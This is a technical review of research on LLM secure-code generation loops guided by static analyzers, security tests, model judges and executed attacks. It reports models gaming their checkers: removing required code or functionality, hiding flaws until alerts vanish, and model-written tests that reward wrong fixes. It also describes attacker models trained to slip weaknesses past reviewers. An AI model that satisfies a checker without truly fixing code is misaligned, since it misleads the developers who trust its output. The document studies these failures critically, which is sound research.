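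## Repair loops steered by a static analyzer

A static analyzer searches source code for known bad patterns without running it. People write its rules, so it doesn't inherit a generator's training, and its standards don't shift from round to round as a self-rewarding critic's can. It also takes very little compute to run. Many secure-coding loops therefore have a model write a program, run an analyzer on it, and return the alerts to the model for repair.

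Security is a good test of such a loop because a program can work, pass the analyzer and still be open to attack. Functional tests mostly try ordinary inputs, so they can miss the unusual ones an attacker looks for. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, give an example from code that GPT-4o had itself criticized and rewritten. The program is supposed to forward users only to pages on one trusted site. It compares the address with a text pattern for the trusted name, but never checks which site the address leads to. An attacker can write the trusted name, then an @ sign, then the name of a hostile site. Browsers treat whatever comes before the @ as a user name and go to the hostile site.

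GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and the analyzers raised no alert because they had no matching rule. When the prompt included a cue such as "open redirect risks", GPT-4o found and fixed the weakness, so it had knowledge that it wasn't using without the cue. A critic can therefore accept a generator's mistake even when the two have nothing in common.

### One detector for the feedback and the score

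Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave five open coding models 1,404 tasks in eight programming languages. After each attempt, a rule-based analyzer called the Insecure Code Detector checked the program. Reflexion is a general method that keeps a record of past failures in the prompt, so the next prompt contained the task, all earlier attempts, and the CWE type of each alert with a short hint. Over three rounds, the average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 76.74%, then 78.40%, then 79.43%.

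The same detector produced both the feedback and these percentages. Per 1,000 programs, it passed 707 at the start and 794 at the end. The model may have fixed the flaws in the additional 87, rewritten them in a form that no rule matches, or dropped the features that contained them. Datta and colleagues ran no functional tests, so a program that had stopped working could still count as a repair. They did use GPT-4o to sort the outputs and counted anything other than complete code as insecure, because the detector would otherwise have passed an answer in plain English, which contains no insecure code.

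The 707 programs that passed at the start are a larger unknown. The detector raised no alert for any flaw in them that it had no rule for, so the loop gave the model no specific reason to change it. Missed flaws raise the measured share of secure programs and false alarms lower it, so the true share could be above or below 79.43%.

The study shows that models can act on alerts but often fail to. After three rounds, the detector still rejected a fifth of the outputs. In the earlier iteration example, progress stopped because the critic found nothing more to flag. Here progress slowed while the detector was still flagging many problems, so we can infer little from the flattening curve about what the detector missed.

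### Twelve gains by one measure and two by another

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) scored every program twice, once with the analyzers and once with a measure the loop never used. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

Four of the methods passed alerts to the model. Two repaired finished programs, one with alerts from the analyzer Bandit and the other with alerts from Semgrep. The other two ran Semgrep after every line the model wrote. When an alert appeared, the software deleted the flagged code, inserted the alert, and had the model continue from there. One of these methods inserted the alert as a comment in the program, and the other, called Steering, put it in the user's message.

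Conditions were most favourable on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks selected because analyzers had flagged a model's solutions to them. All four methods significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no alert with all three models, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points across the 12 comparisons. The independent measure, the share of programs that worked and had no exploitable flaw as judged by GPT-5.1, rose significantly in 2 of the 12, both with DeepSeek.

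The table gives the results for Steering, before and after.

| Model | Works, no alert | Works, judged secure | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% | 72.6% → 57.5% |

A noisier second measure could explain the drop from 12 significant results to 2, but it doesn't explain the direction of the other ten. The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of those, stayed the same in one and rose in two. The judge used for the second measure is somewhat rough. Two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge gave the same label on 28 of those 33.

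False alarms may explain most of the gap. Among DeepSeek's working first attempts, the analyzers flagged about 86% of the programs the judge rated secure and about 94% of those it rated insecure. Rewriting a secure program until the alert disappears raises the alert-free count without changing the program's security. Secure programs with an alert made up about 45% of all DeepSeek's first attempts, so they could account for nearly all of the 47-point rise under Steering.

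Lunghi and colleagues also warn that steering a model with an analyzer can hide a flaw without removing it. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases where a Semgrep rule interrupted the model, the alert disappeared and the program worked, but a flaw remained. These figures are upper limits on how often flaws were hidden, because the remaining flaw may have been unrelated to the alert.

The analyzer may not account for all of DeepSeek's real gain either. A Self-Refine loop with no analyzer raised the share of working, secure programs by 11.0 points, compared with 11.9 for Steering. Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, while Steering used 1.7 times as many. For this model, the alerts mostly reduced the number of output tokens needed for an improvement that was available without them.

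On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with their own security tests, the problem was a true blind spot. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, so even perfect repair of every flagged program would have left more than 94% of them unfixed. None of the methods significantly improved security on these tasks.

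In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found a similar pattern in a review of 628 studies and a new comparison of techniques for improving generated code. Each technique got the same number of model calls as a simple baseline that samples several programs and keeps the top-ranked one. An analyzer feedback loop clearly beat this baseline only on issue counts from its own analyzer, and a model judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. Techniques aimed at security reduced detector alerts far more often than they increased the amount of working, secure code.

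### An alert that contradicts the task

BaxBench has models write small web applications, then attacks the running applications. Each task requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment it runs in, so that the tests can reach it. One Semgrep rule flags this setting, which can expose a program needlessly in other circumstances.

The Steering prompt told the models to follow an alert's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task. Lunghi and colleagues found 83 cases in which this alert interrupted a model whose unguided program worked. In 79 of them, the model removed the required setting anyway.

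With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that the attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Attacks can't succeed against a server that nobody can reach, so a lower break-in rate doesn't by itself show that the applications became more secure. Even a held-out check that uses real attacks can mislead when it covers only one of the things a user needs.

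This failure resembles over-optimization more than a blind spot, although no training was involved. The models satisfied the analyzer's rule but damaged the code. Human programmers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves their code intact.

The models did not always follow the analyzer's alerts. Many tasks required the program to fetch addresses supplied by its users, and when an alert flagged this behaviour, DeepSeek kept it in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them, because telling the model to ignore such alerts did not work reliably.

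They also recommend forwarding only alerts with a simple, local fix. One rule flags code that should use a safer parser for XML, a common data format, and the model can usually fix this by replacing one library with another. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2 programs. Another rule flags eval, a function that runs text as code, and removing it usually means rewriting the surrounding program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

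### Defences lost over repeated edits

Security can also decline in a loop meant for something else, such as making a program faster. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which analyzers and expert reviewers had found no flaws. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row, with no human or analyzer steering the revisions. In separate runs, they asked for more speed, more features, better security, or just a better program.

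Analyzers and manual review found an average of 2.1 flaws per program in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, and requests for better security led to 38. Even when asked for security, the model often replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions or misused the libraries. Only 27% of the security rounds made the program safer on balance, and most of those were among the first three. The abstract also reports a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the programs started with none, so the baseline for that percentage is unclear.

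An obvious safeguard is a gate that rejects any edit that adds an alert. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, tested one with GPT-5-Nano on 24 Python and Java programs. They used four kinds of request for each program, which gave 96 chains of ten edits each. Without protection, 11.5% of the chains ended with more serious Semgrep alerts than they began with. With a Semgrep gate, none did, but this result was guaranteed because the gate rejects any edit that adds the alerts being counted.

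Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the loop, then reviewed the original and final programs for security problems that the analyzer's rules don't cover, such as missing checks. By its count, these problems had increased in 20.8% of the gated chains, compared with 12.5% of the unprotected ones.

In one example, the model was asked to simplify a program with defences against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The model deleted a function that validated the user's input. The program still used parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Semgrep and CodeQL reported no new vulnerability.

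Suppose the deleted function had allowed only letters and digits in a customer's name. If an attacker enters a name containing part of a database command, the original program rejects it. The simplified program searches for a customer with that name and finds none, so the attack still fails, and the analyzers correctly report no injection flaw. But suppose the attacker registers a name containing a short script, and another page displays customers' names without cleaning them. The original program would have rejected the name at registration, but the simplified program accepts it, and the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens that page.

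This kind of analyzer checks code for bad patterns. The edit removed good code and left no bad pattern, so the gate had nothing to reject. Whether the program became exploitable depends on the rest of the system, so a reviewer's judgment of the edit can reasonably differ from the analyzer's result.

The example shows that the gate can let damage through, but the evidence that it makes damage more common is much weaker. If the percentages refer to all 96 chains, the comparison is 20 chains against 12, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The reviewer's percentages for all seven methods correspond to even numbers of chains out of 96, which suggests that the reviewer may have examined only 48 per method. In that case the comparison is 10 against 6, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. The chains also came from only 24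 programs, so they were not fully independent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. Their other measurements don't support this. The total volume of edits was slightly lower with the gate (71,348 lines) than without it (71,998). A gate that ran only functional tests had the highest rate of hidden degradation, 22.9%. Combining the tests with the analyzer gave a rate of 12.5%, the same as with no protection. Differences of this size may be mostly noise. Some of it could come from the reviewing model, since people checked its counts only for the published examples.

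The full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method did clearly better, with hidden degradation in 2.1% of chains. A difference between 20 chains and 2, or between 10 and 1, is unlikely to be chance. Before each edit, the method lists the protective parts of the program, such as validation functions and permission checks, and it rejects edits that remove them. It completed only 77% of the requested edits, so part of the benefit may come from making fewer changes. The reviewer was also looking for missing defences, and the method is designed to keep defences in place, so this score is not entirely independent of the safeguard.

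### How much analyzers miss

The analyzers' miss rate varied widely across settings. It was lowest in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which trained attacker models to write working patches that hide a known kind of weakness, and reviewer models to detect them. The researchers ran a real attack against each patch. In a sample of 600 patches, a static analyzer missed 19 of the 409 that the attack could exploit, or 4.6%. It also flagged 35 of the 191 patches on which no exploit worked.

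The table compares this audit with the other studies that report enough data to calculate a miss rate. J is Youden's J, as before, and a value near zero means the analyzer is useless as a filter. All the J values and some of the false-rejection rates were calculated for this report from the published figures.

| Code and analyzer | How flaws were established | Flaws missed | Secure code flagged | J |
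|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peer Pressure* patches, purpose-built analyzer | Working exploits | 4.6% | 18% | 0.77 |
| RiskyPy programs by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Model judge | 6.2% | 86% | 0.08 |
| Self-critiqued programs by GPT-4o, Semgrep | Human labels | 46% | 32% | 0.22 |
| BaxBench applications by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Attacks on the running application | 67.6% | 36% | −0.03 |
| SecEvalPlus programs by DeepSeek, Semgrep and Bandit | Security tests | 95.8% | 2% | 0.02 |

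The analyzer in *Peer Pressure* had unusual advantages. Pahwa and colleagues fixed the kinds of weakness in advance, and the analyzer used the same list of dangerous function calls that had helped them choose where to plant weaknesses. It compared the code before and after each patch, which narrowed its search. The attackers also gained nothing by evading it, because their rewards depended on running exploits and on the reviewer models. In a repair loop, by contrast, the model keeps rewriting the code until it passes the analyzer. The 4.6% is therefore good evidence that rules work well on the flaws they describe, but it can't be safely generalized to other flaws.

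The same two analyzers were about equally useless as filters on RiskyPy and SecEvalPlus. They flagged nearly everything on RiskyPy and nearly nothing on SecEvalPlus. A developer who didn't also measure false alarms would think their low miss rate on RiskyPy was excellent.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for weaknesses in code that had already passed static analysis. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three security collections, and 654 triggered no alert. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of these, and a second agent built on the same model tried to exploit them in an isolated environment. The second agent confirmed at least one weakness in 83 programs, or 12.7% of the 654.

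That share is hard to apply elsewhere. The agent never attacked the 419 programs in which the first step found nothing, so it could have missed many flaws. On the other hand, 88% of the confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, whose programming tasks are closer to ordinary requests, only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses were confirmed.

The attacking agent may also have too readily confirmed weaknesses proposed by another agent from the same model family. It confirmed all 29 suspected weaknesses of two types that involve predictable random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming these often required only showing that the random-number generator wasn't cryptographic, which both agents could recognize from the same line of code. They suggest using models from different families to propose and confirm weaknesses, or having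 people audit a sample.

Adding a second analyzer helps less than one might expect, because it can miss many of the same flaws as the first. Reviewers found the targeted flaw in 39% of the 1,080 GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari studied. CodeQL missed 66% of these flaws and Semgrep missed 46%. If their errors had been independent, both tools would have missed about 30% of the flaws. They both missed 42%, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5. Analyzers written by different teams can share blind spots, probably because some flaws have no simple pattern that a rule could describe. Bandit and Semgrep also share rules for several common patterns, so a clean report from one is weak evidence that a loop steered by the other has worked.

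Overall totals can hide these errors. Semgrep passed 60% of the GPT-4o programs and the reviewers considered 61% secure, but the totals were close only because Semgrep's misses and false alarms happened to balance. It classified only 65% of individual programs correctly. Based on its published error rates, keeping only the programs Semgrep passed would have reduced the share with the targeted flaw from 39% to about 30%.

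None of these studies establishes that models are especially prone to the flaws that analyzers miss. That would require comparing their flaws with human programmers' flaws of the same types. But even if models aren't especially prone to those flaws, a repair loop leaves them behind while removing the ones its analyzer catches, as in the earlier revision example. Semgrep's 46% miss rate comes from code written without analyzer feedback, so the rate would probably be higher after several rounds of repair guided by Semgrep. If developers kept the alert-free programs as training data, the next generator would learn from the remaining flaws.

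## Secure-code training data filtered by a scanner or by tests

Some developers train a model on programs that a static analyzer has cleared, so that the trained model needs no analyzer while it writes.

In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind that runs without human inspection. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the official description of a CWE and asked for a program with that flaw. The pipeline kept the program only if two analyzers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the flaw. The models then wrote five repairs for each confirmed program. Each repair that passed the same analyzers formed a training pair with its flawed original.

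The models wrote 1,560 flawed programs, of which the analyzers confirmed 475. The final set has 856 pairs and covers 25 of the 44 CWEs that Li and colleagues started with. Because this filter discarded so much, they also tried a simpler method, in which they requested secure code directly and kept whatever neither analyzer flagged. It produced 15,600 programs covering all 44 CWEs, for about $224 in model fees.

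### Two flaws in the pipeline

Suppose a program takes a user name from the command line and pastes it into a shell command. Anyone who types a semicolon and a second command can run that second command. Both analyzers have a rule for outside text that reaches a shell, so both flag the program. The model rewrites it to avoid the shell, the alerts disappear, and the original and the rewrite form a correct training example.

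Suppose a program saves every visitor's data in a shared cache with no limit on the number of entries, so an attacker can fill the memory, and neither analyzer has a rule for this flaw. When the pipeline prompts the model to write a program with this flaw, the model does so, but the analyzers don't flag it. The pipeline then discards the program as a failed attempt, so the training pairs contain nothing about unlimited caches. In the simpler scheme, a model prompted for secure code may write the same cache, and the pipeline stores it as an example of secure code.

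If the program with the shell command also has an unlimited cache, the repair fixes the command but leaves the cache in the half of the pair that the model learns to imitate. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found that fixing one weakness often introduced another in the same program. When a repair adds a flaw, the final scan removes it only if the scanner has a rule for it.

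Li and colleagues suggest that models in Secure-Instruct often failed to write the requested flaw, but they don't report how many of the 1,085 rejected programs contained a flaw that at least one analyzer missed.

### Gains by CodeQL and by tests

Li and colleagues trained four small open models and scored them on two benchmarks. CWEBench, which they assembled, counts a program as secure if CodeQL raises no alert, so CodeQL both helped filter the training data and measured the result. CWEval runs tests on each program to check whether it works and whether it is secure. The table gives the results before and after training on the larger, simpler data set.

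| Model | No CodeQL alert (CWEBench) | Passes security tests (CWEval) | Works and passes security tests (CWEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 17.8% → 33.7% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 20.4% → 27.9% | 12.5% → 18.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 16.2% → 15.5% | 6.1% → 7.4% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 17.9% → 16.4% | 7.4% → 7.5% |

All four models improved by 8 to 22 points when scored by CodeQL. On the security tests, CodeLlama and Mistral improved, but StarCoder and CodeGen2 got slightly worse. The training clearly worked for the first two models, while the other two mostly learned to avoid CodeQL alerts. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't directly measure CodeQL's errors.

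SafeCoder, an earlier method that trains on 465 real security fixes, had a similar problem. It raised CodeLlama's score on CWEBench from 47.6% to 60.6% but lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval from 8.9% to 7.1%.

Li and colleagues read 291 programs that CodeQL had passed on CWEBench and found all of them secure. This is strong evidence that CodeQL's passes are reliable on this benchmark, but many of the tasks come from CodeQL's own collection of examples, so they involve flaws that CodeQL has rules for. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL missed 66% of the flaws.

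Confirming a flaw before repairing it brought no clear benefit. When Li and colleagues cut the simpler data set to about the size of the paired one, the two gave similar CodeQL scores. Much of the simpler scheme's advantage therefore came from having more data.

### More rounds of scanning

HexaCoder (2024) also uses CodeQL to guide a model as it writes secure training examples. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses CodeQL and Bandit to build DiSCo, a data set of 9,987 pairs. GPT-4o wrote an insecure and a secure version of each program, and the analyzers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure versions. That figure fell to 12.7% after GPT-4o revised them once in response to the alerts, and to 9.4% after three revisions.

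The analyzers raised fewer alerts on the data after the extra revisions, but training on it did not produce a better model. StarCoder2-7B trained on the data revised once wrote programs with alerts 11.4% of the time and solved 38.9% of ordinary coding problems. With the data revised three times, the figures were 12.2% and 36.5%. These differences are small enough to be noise, but Saqib and colleagues also noticed that the later revisions were over-engineered.

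Saqib and colleagues' training method concentrates on the few places where the two versions of a program differ, and includes a term that keeps the model close to ordinary good code. Training without that term gave a stronger sign of over-optimization. The alert rate fell further, to 8.0%, but the share of coding problems solved fell to 27.4%. They explain that a model can satisfy analyzers by writing incoherent code.

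The trained StarCoder2 also had a far lower alert rate than GPT-4o, which had written its training data (11.4% compared with 53.2%). CodeQL and Bandit both shaped the data and scored the results, so some of this advantage may come from a style that suits the two tools. The 11.4% also cannot be compared with Secure-Instruct's scores. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that results across this field are incomparable because each method uses its own data sets and analyzers.

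### Four methods on the same programs

In *Poster*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) summarize their re-test of four secure-coding methods, which applied three analyzers, two language models and functional tests to the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model, CodeGuard+ restricts what it can write, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

Most earlier work had relied on CodeQL, which passed nearly all programs from every method and from the unmodified models, leaving almost no room for a gain. The other analyzers passed far fewer. For Qwen2.5-Coder trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL passed 98.8% of programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

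The researchers checked a small sample by hand. The published counts cover 42 programs, half of them flawed.

| Critic | Flawed programs missed | Secure programs flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0.10 |
| Bandit | 18 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 0.05 |
| Bearer | 12 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 0.00 |

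The sample is too small to rank the five, but none would have worked well as a filter, because the analyzers passed most of the flawed programs and the language models rejected most of the secure ones.

Dai and colleagues then counted a program as a success only if it passed every functional test and none of the three analyzers flagged it. By this measure, most of the methods did worse than the unmodified model, and some cut its success rate by more than half. PromSec with GPT-3.5 was typical. On BigCodeBench, a set of general programming tasks, it raised the share of programs that Bearer did not flag from 64.5% to 73.3%, and the share that Bandit did not flag from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share that passed every functional test fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the success rate fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

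CodeGuard+ raised the combined score for CodeLlama and Mistral, partly because the researchers chose its restrictions based on the weaknesses that the analyzers had found in the unmodified model's code.

The programs often became "secure" by doing less. On BigCodeBench, an average of 42% of the programs that had been both working and secure stopped working under the new method. The researchers also read DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, the new version simply left out the vulnerable code.

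The combined score still depends on analyzers that miss many flaws, so it probably overstates how much of the code is secure. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-tested three of the methods with tests that check both security and function. CodeQL passed 66.3% of SVEN's programs, 64.8% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's, but only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, respectively, worked and passed the security tests. PromSec, which revises code until an analyzer finds no more flaws, had the best CodeQL score but also the most broken programs, at 60%. Without scores for the unmodified models on these tests, we can't tell how much each method helped or harmed.

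### Agents that repeat a flaw they have fixed

Security tests can also serve as the critic inside a loop. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that revises a library of written security principles instead of the model's weights. A coding agent reads the library before each task, and accepted revisions accumulate in the library much as training examples do in a dataset.

The first experiment tested whether agents learn from their own security failures. Three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6. In 14 sequences of tasks, each agent started from a working program it had written that failed its security tests. When the agents saw the failing tests, they fixed the program 85.7% of the time. In new sessions, they repeated the same type of weakness in 26.7% of later runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never encountered the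 earlier failure. None of them had saved a note about the fix, although they could have.

The agents evidently could write secure code but didn't do so unprompted, much like the models that corrected their errors only after the word "Wait". General advice hardly helped. The agents introduced the weakness in 24.2% of runs when the prompt included all 218 principles from a published guide, and in 23.3% when it included only the relevant ones. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered the rate to 16.7%. For an unlimited cache, the principle in the published guide is "Validate data length." The restated version is to limit both the number and the size of entries whenever code adds a caller's data to a shared, long-lived store.

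### Keeping a revision only if fresh runs support it

PRECEPT automates this restating. The agent attempts 507 training tasks, and separate instances of the same model study the failures and draft changes to the library. The agent then runs with the old and new libraries, and a program compares the test results. The model instances can veto a revision that meets the acceptance criterion but can't approve one that doesn't. A blind spot in the model can therefore keep a good revision out of the library, but it can't get a harmful one accepted unless the tests also miss the harm.

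The comparison uses fresh runs because a task chosen for its recent failures will often go better next time by luck alone. Guo and colleagues measured this effect with an earlier version of the criterion. Revisions with no effect were accepted 68% of the time when judged on the same runs used to choose their target tasks, and 12% of the time when judged on fresh runs. Xu and colleagues' translation loop had a related problem, since it kept any rewrite that scored well by luck.

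The final criterion is fairly lenient. An improvement needs to exceed only half its standard error, which a useless revision would do about 31% of the time on any one measure. To stop small losses from adding up, the criterion also rejects a revision if the amount of working code is clearly more than 3 points below that of the agent without a library. This testing took between 35,600 and 46,400 runs of the agent for each library.

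Guo and colleagues tested the final libraries on 129 tasks from families that the loop had never used. Depending on the agent, 97.1% to 98.5% of working programs were secure with a library, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% without one. Only about half of all programs worked, so the share that both worked and were secure was lower, at 47.8% to 50.6% with a library and 36.9% to 41.7% without one. The share that worked did not fall for any agent, so the gain did not come from breaking insecure programs. On the earlier sequences of tasks, the rate of repeated weaknesses fell from 26.7% to 11.5%.

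The gain was larger on the training tasks, which shaped the libraries, than on unseen test tasks. Across the three runs, the share of working, secure programs on the training tasks rose from 55–58% to 74–81%. On the test tasks, the final libraries beat the published principles they started from by 7.0 to 8.1 points.

### Which parts of the loop mattered

Guo and colleagues removed the components one at a time in shorter, 20-step runs with Qwen Code to find out what each contributed.

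| Version | Revisions kept | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7 | 45.7% | 96.4% |
| Without changes to the library's organization | 6 | 44.5% | 93.5% |
| Without the acceptance criterion | 19 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Without the analysis of failures | 7 | 41.9% | 91.2% |
| Without pooling results across rounds | 4 | 40.7% | 88.8% |
| Without records of what the agent did | 5 | 39.7% | 85.3% |
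| Published principles, no revisions | – | 40.7% | 85.5% |

Accepting every revision that could be applied still preserved about half of the gain in working, secure code over the published principles. The filter therefore helped but was not the main source of improvement. The tests still influenced that run, though, because the model instances read the test results when drafting revisions.

Keeping the filter but no longer pooling results across rounds did more damage than removing the filter. The filter may have rejected good revisions because results from a single round were noisy. But each row comes from one run, and Guo and colleagues warn that differences of a few points are within normal variation, so the table is better evidence for the method as a whole than for the ranking of its parts.

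### What the security tests can detect

In PRECEPT's results, "secure" means that a program passed the benchmark's security tests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a library could end up helping programs pass these tests without making code secure in general. The unseen tasks don't remove this risk, because they come from the same benchmark and cover the same 17 types of weakness.

The unlimited cache shows both a strength and a limit of the tests. On the 10 test tasks involving unlimited use of resources, Codex never wrote secure code when it had no guidance or only the published principles. With its learned library, it wrote working, secure code in 68% of runs. These 10 tasks accounted for about three fifths of its net gain across all 129 tasks. An analyzer with no rule for the flaw would have accepted every program Codex wrote for these tasks without the library.

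Suppose the tests store too many entries but never a single enormous one. A principle that limits only the number of entries would get a full score, although an attacker could still fill the memory with one large entry. Adding a size limit would not raise the score, so nothing in the loop would favor adding one. With enough rounds, the loop approaches the level of security that its tests can detect.

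Tests by other authors provide some reassurance. On 10 Python tasks from CWEval, the library that Qwen Code had learned raised the share of working programs that were secure from 70.2% to 88.6%. Published principles alone did about as well, at 89.9%, but only 79.0% of programs written with them worked, compared with 87.9% for the learned library.

Averages over all tasks can also hide damage to some of them. One learned principle was for Codex to fill in text templates with a standard Python function. The function misread the double braces in some web-page templates, and on the 10 test tasks involving command injection, the share of working programs fell from 69% to 46%. All programs that still worked were secure, so the security figure for these tasks stayed at 100%.

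PRECEPT brought no measurable benefit in larger projects. On 48 requests for new features in real Python projects, Codex wrote working, secure code 6.9% of the time, with or without a library learned from similar requests. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest gain. In one task involving the web-template tool Jinja, Codex followed the relevant principle and neutralized dangerous characters in the values of a page's attributes, but the flaw was in the attributes' names, where a space let an attacker add another attribute.

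## Model judges against executed attacks in secure coding

PRECEPT relied on security tests that came with its benchmark. Most new programming tasks have no such tests, so developers often use a language model as the critic. The model can read a program and judge it, write tests for it, or attack it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options with a static analyzer. Its system, FALCON, has a model write the attacks but bases the verdict on what the program does under attack.

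### How FALCON tests a program

Suppose a function should read files from only one folder. FALCON's attacking model writes a script that puts a file containing a unique marker just outside that folder, then calls the function with a path beginning with "../", which means one folder up. The script records the value returned, any error, and any command or network address the function tried to use, without stating what should happen.

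A badly written script could open the file itself and print the marker, which would look like a leak even if the function were safe. To filter out such scripts, FALCON checks before each run that the script doesn't replace the function under attack or perform the sensitive operation itself. After the run, it checks that the function was called and caused the suspicious event. On a benchmark of larger projects, the filter discarded 11.4% of 24,515 scripts.

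A verifier then checks each record, first for crashes such as memory errors and then against 21 fixed rules, each describing the visible result of one kind of attack. In the example, a rule would match if the marker appeared in the function's output. If no rule matches and the record isn't plainly harmless, a model judges the record without seeing the source code.

When an attack succeeds, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason for the verdict, and revises the program. If the filter discards every script, FALCON reports that it has no evidence instead of calling the program secure.

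### Five rounds of repair

Le and colleagues ran four repair loops on the 119 tasks of CWEval, all with GPT-5.4-mini as the coding model. The loops differed only in where the feedback came from. The held-out measure was the share of programs that both worked and passed CWEval's security tests, which none of the loops had access to. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

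| Source of feedback | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) | Working, secure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge reading the code | +16.0 | 0 | 72 → 72 |
| Tests written wholly by the attacking model | +11.8 | −1.7 | 73 → 71 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 | 73 → 81 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 | 73 → 103 |

The model judge rated 19 more programs secure after five rounds than at the start, but the number that passed the hidden tests was the same. The judge's feedback did change the programs, as six more passed in Python, four fewer in C++, and two fewer in Go.

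CodeQL's feedback helped a little, as scanner-guided repair sometimes does, and its verdicts slightly understated the gain. FALCON overstated its gain by 8 points, but most of its reported progress was real. With 119 tasks, chance could explain a shift of several programs, so the order of the other three methods is uncertain, but it can't explain FALCON's shift of 30.

The loop with model-written tests peaked at 77 good programs in the third round, then lost six. These tests were also executed, so running the code isn't enough. Unlike FALCON's check, they required the model to state the correct result in advance. When asked for a forbidden file, a secure function might raise an error, return nothing or return empty text. If a test passes only when the function raises an error, the other two responses fail, and the coding model then rewrites a program that was already secure. FALCON would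 accept all three because the marker never appears.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often models get such tests wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to catch faulty bug fixes, and Rajan ran them on the correct fix. Of the 105 tests that ran to a result, 65 failed. Some used a wrong import path, and others demanded the opposite of the documented behaviour. The study used ordinary bugs and an older model, so the rate may be quite different for GPT-5.4-mini's security tests. Still, the same kind of mistake would explain the decline.

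### Judging code and judging behaviour

Le and colleagues also measured how accurately different critics identify insecure programs. They used programs by three OpenAI models and CWEval's own attack inputs, for which the right verdicts were known. The table shows how often each critic was right, how many insecure cases it missed and how many secure ones it flagged as insecure.

| Critic | Evidence | Accuracy | Insecure missed | Secure flagged |
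|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Source code | 60.0% | 29.9% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Source code | 61.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Source code | 67.2% | 26.9% | 37.3% |
| CodeQL | Source code | 56.7% | 66.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Record of the run | 78.3% | 23.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Record of the run | 88.0% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Record of the run | 83.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
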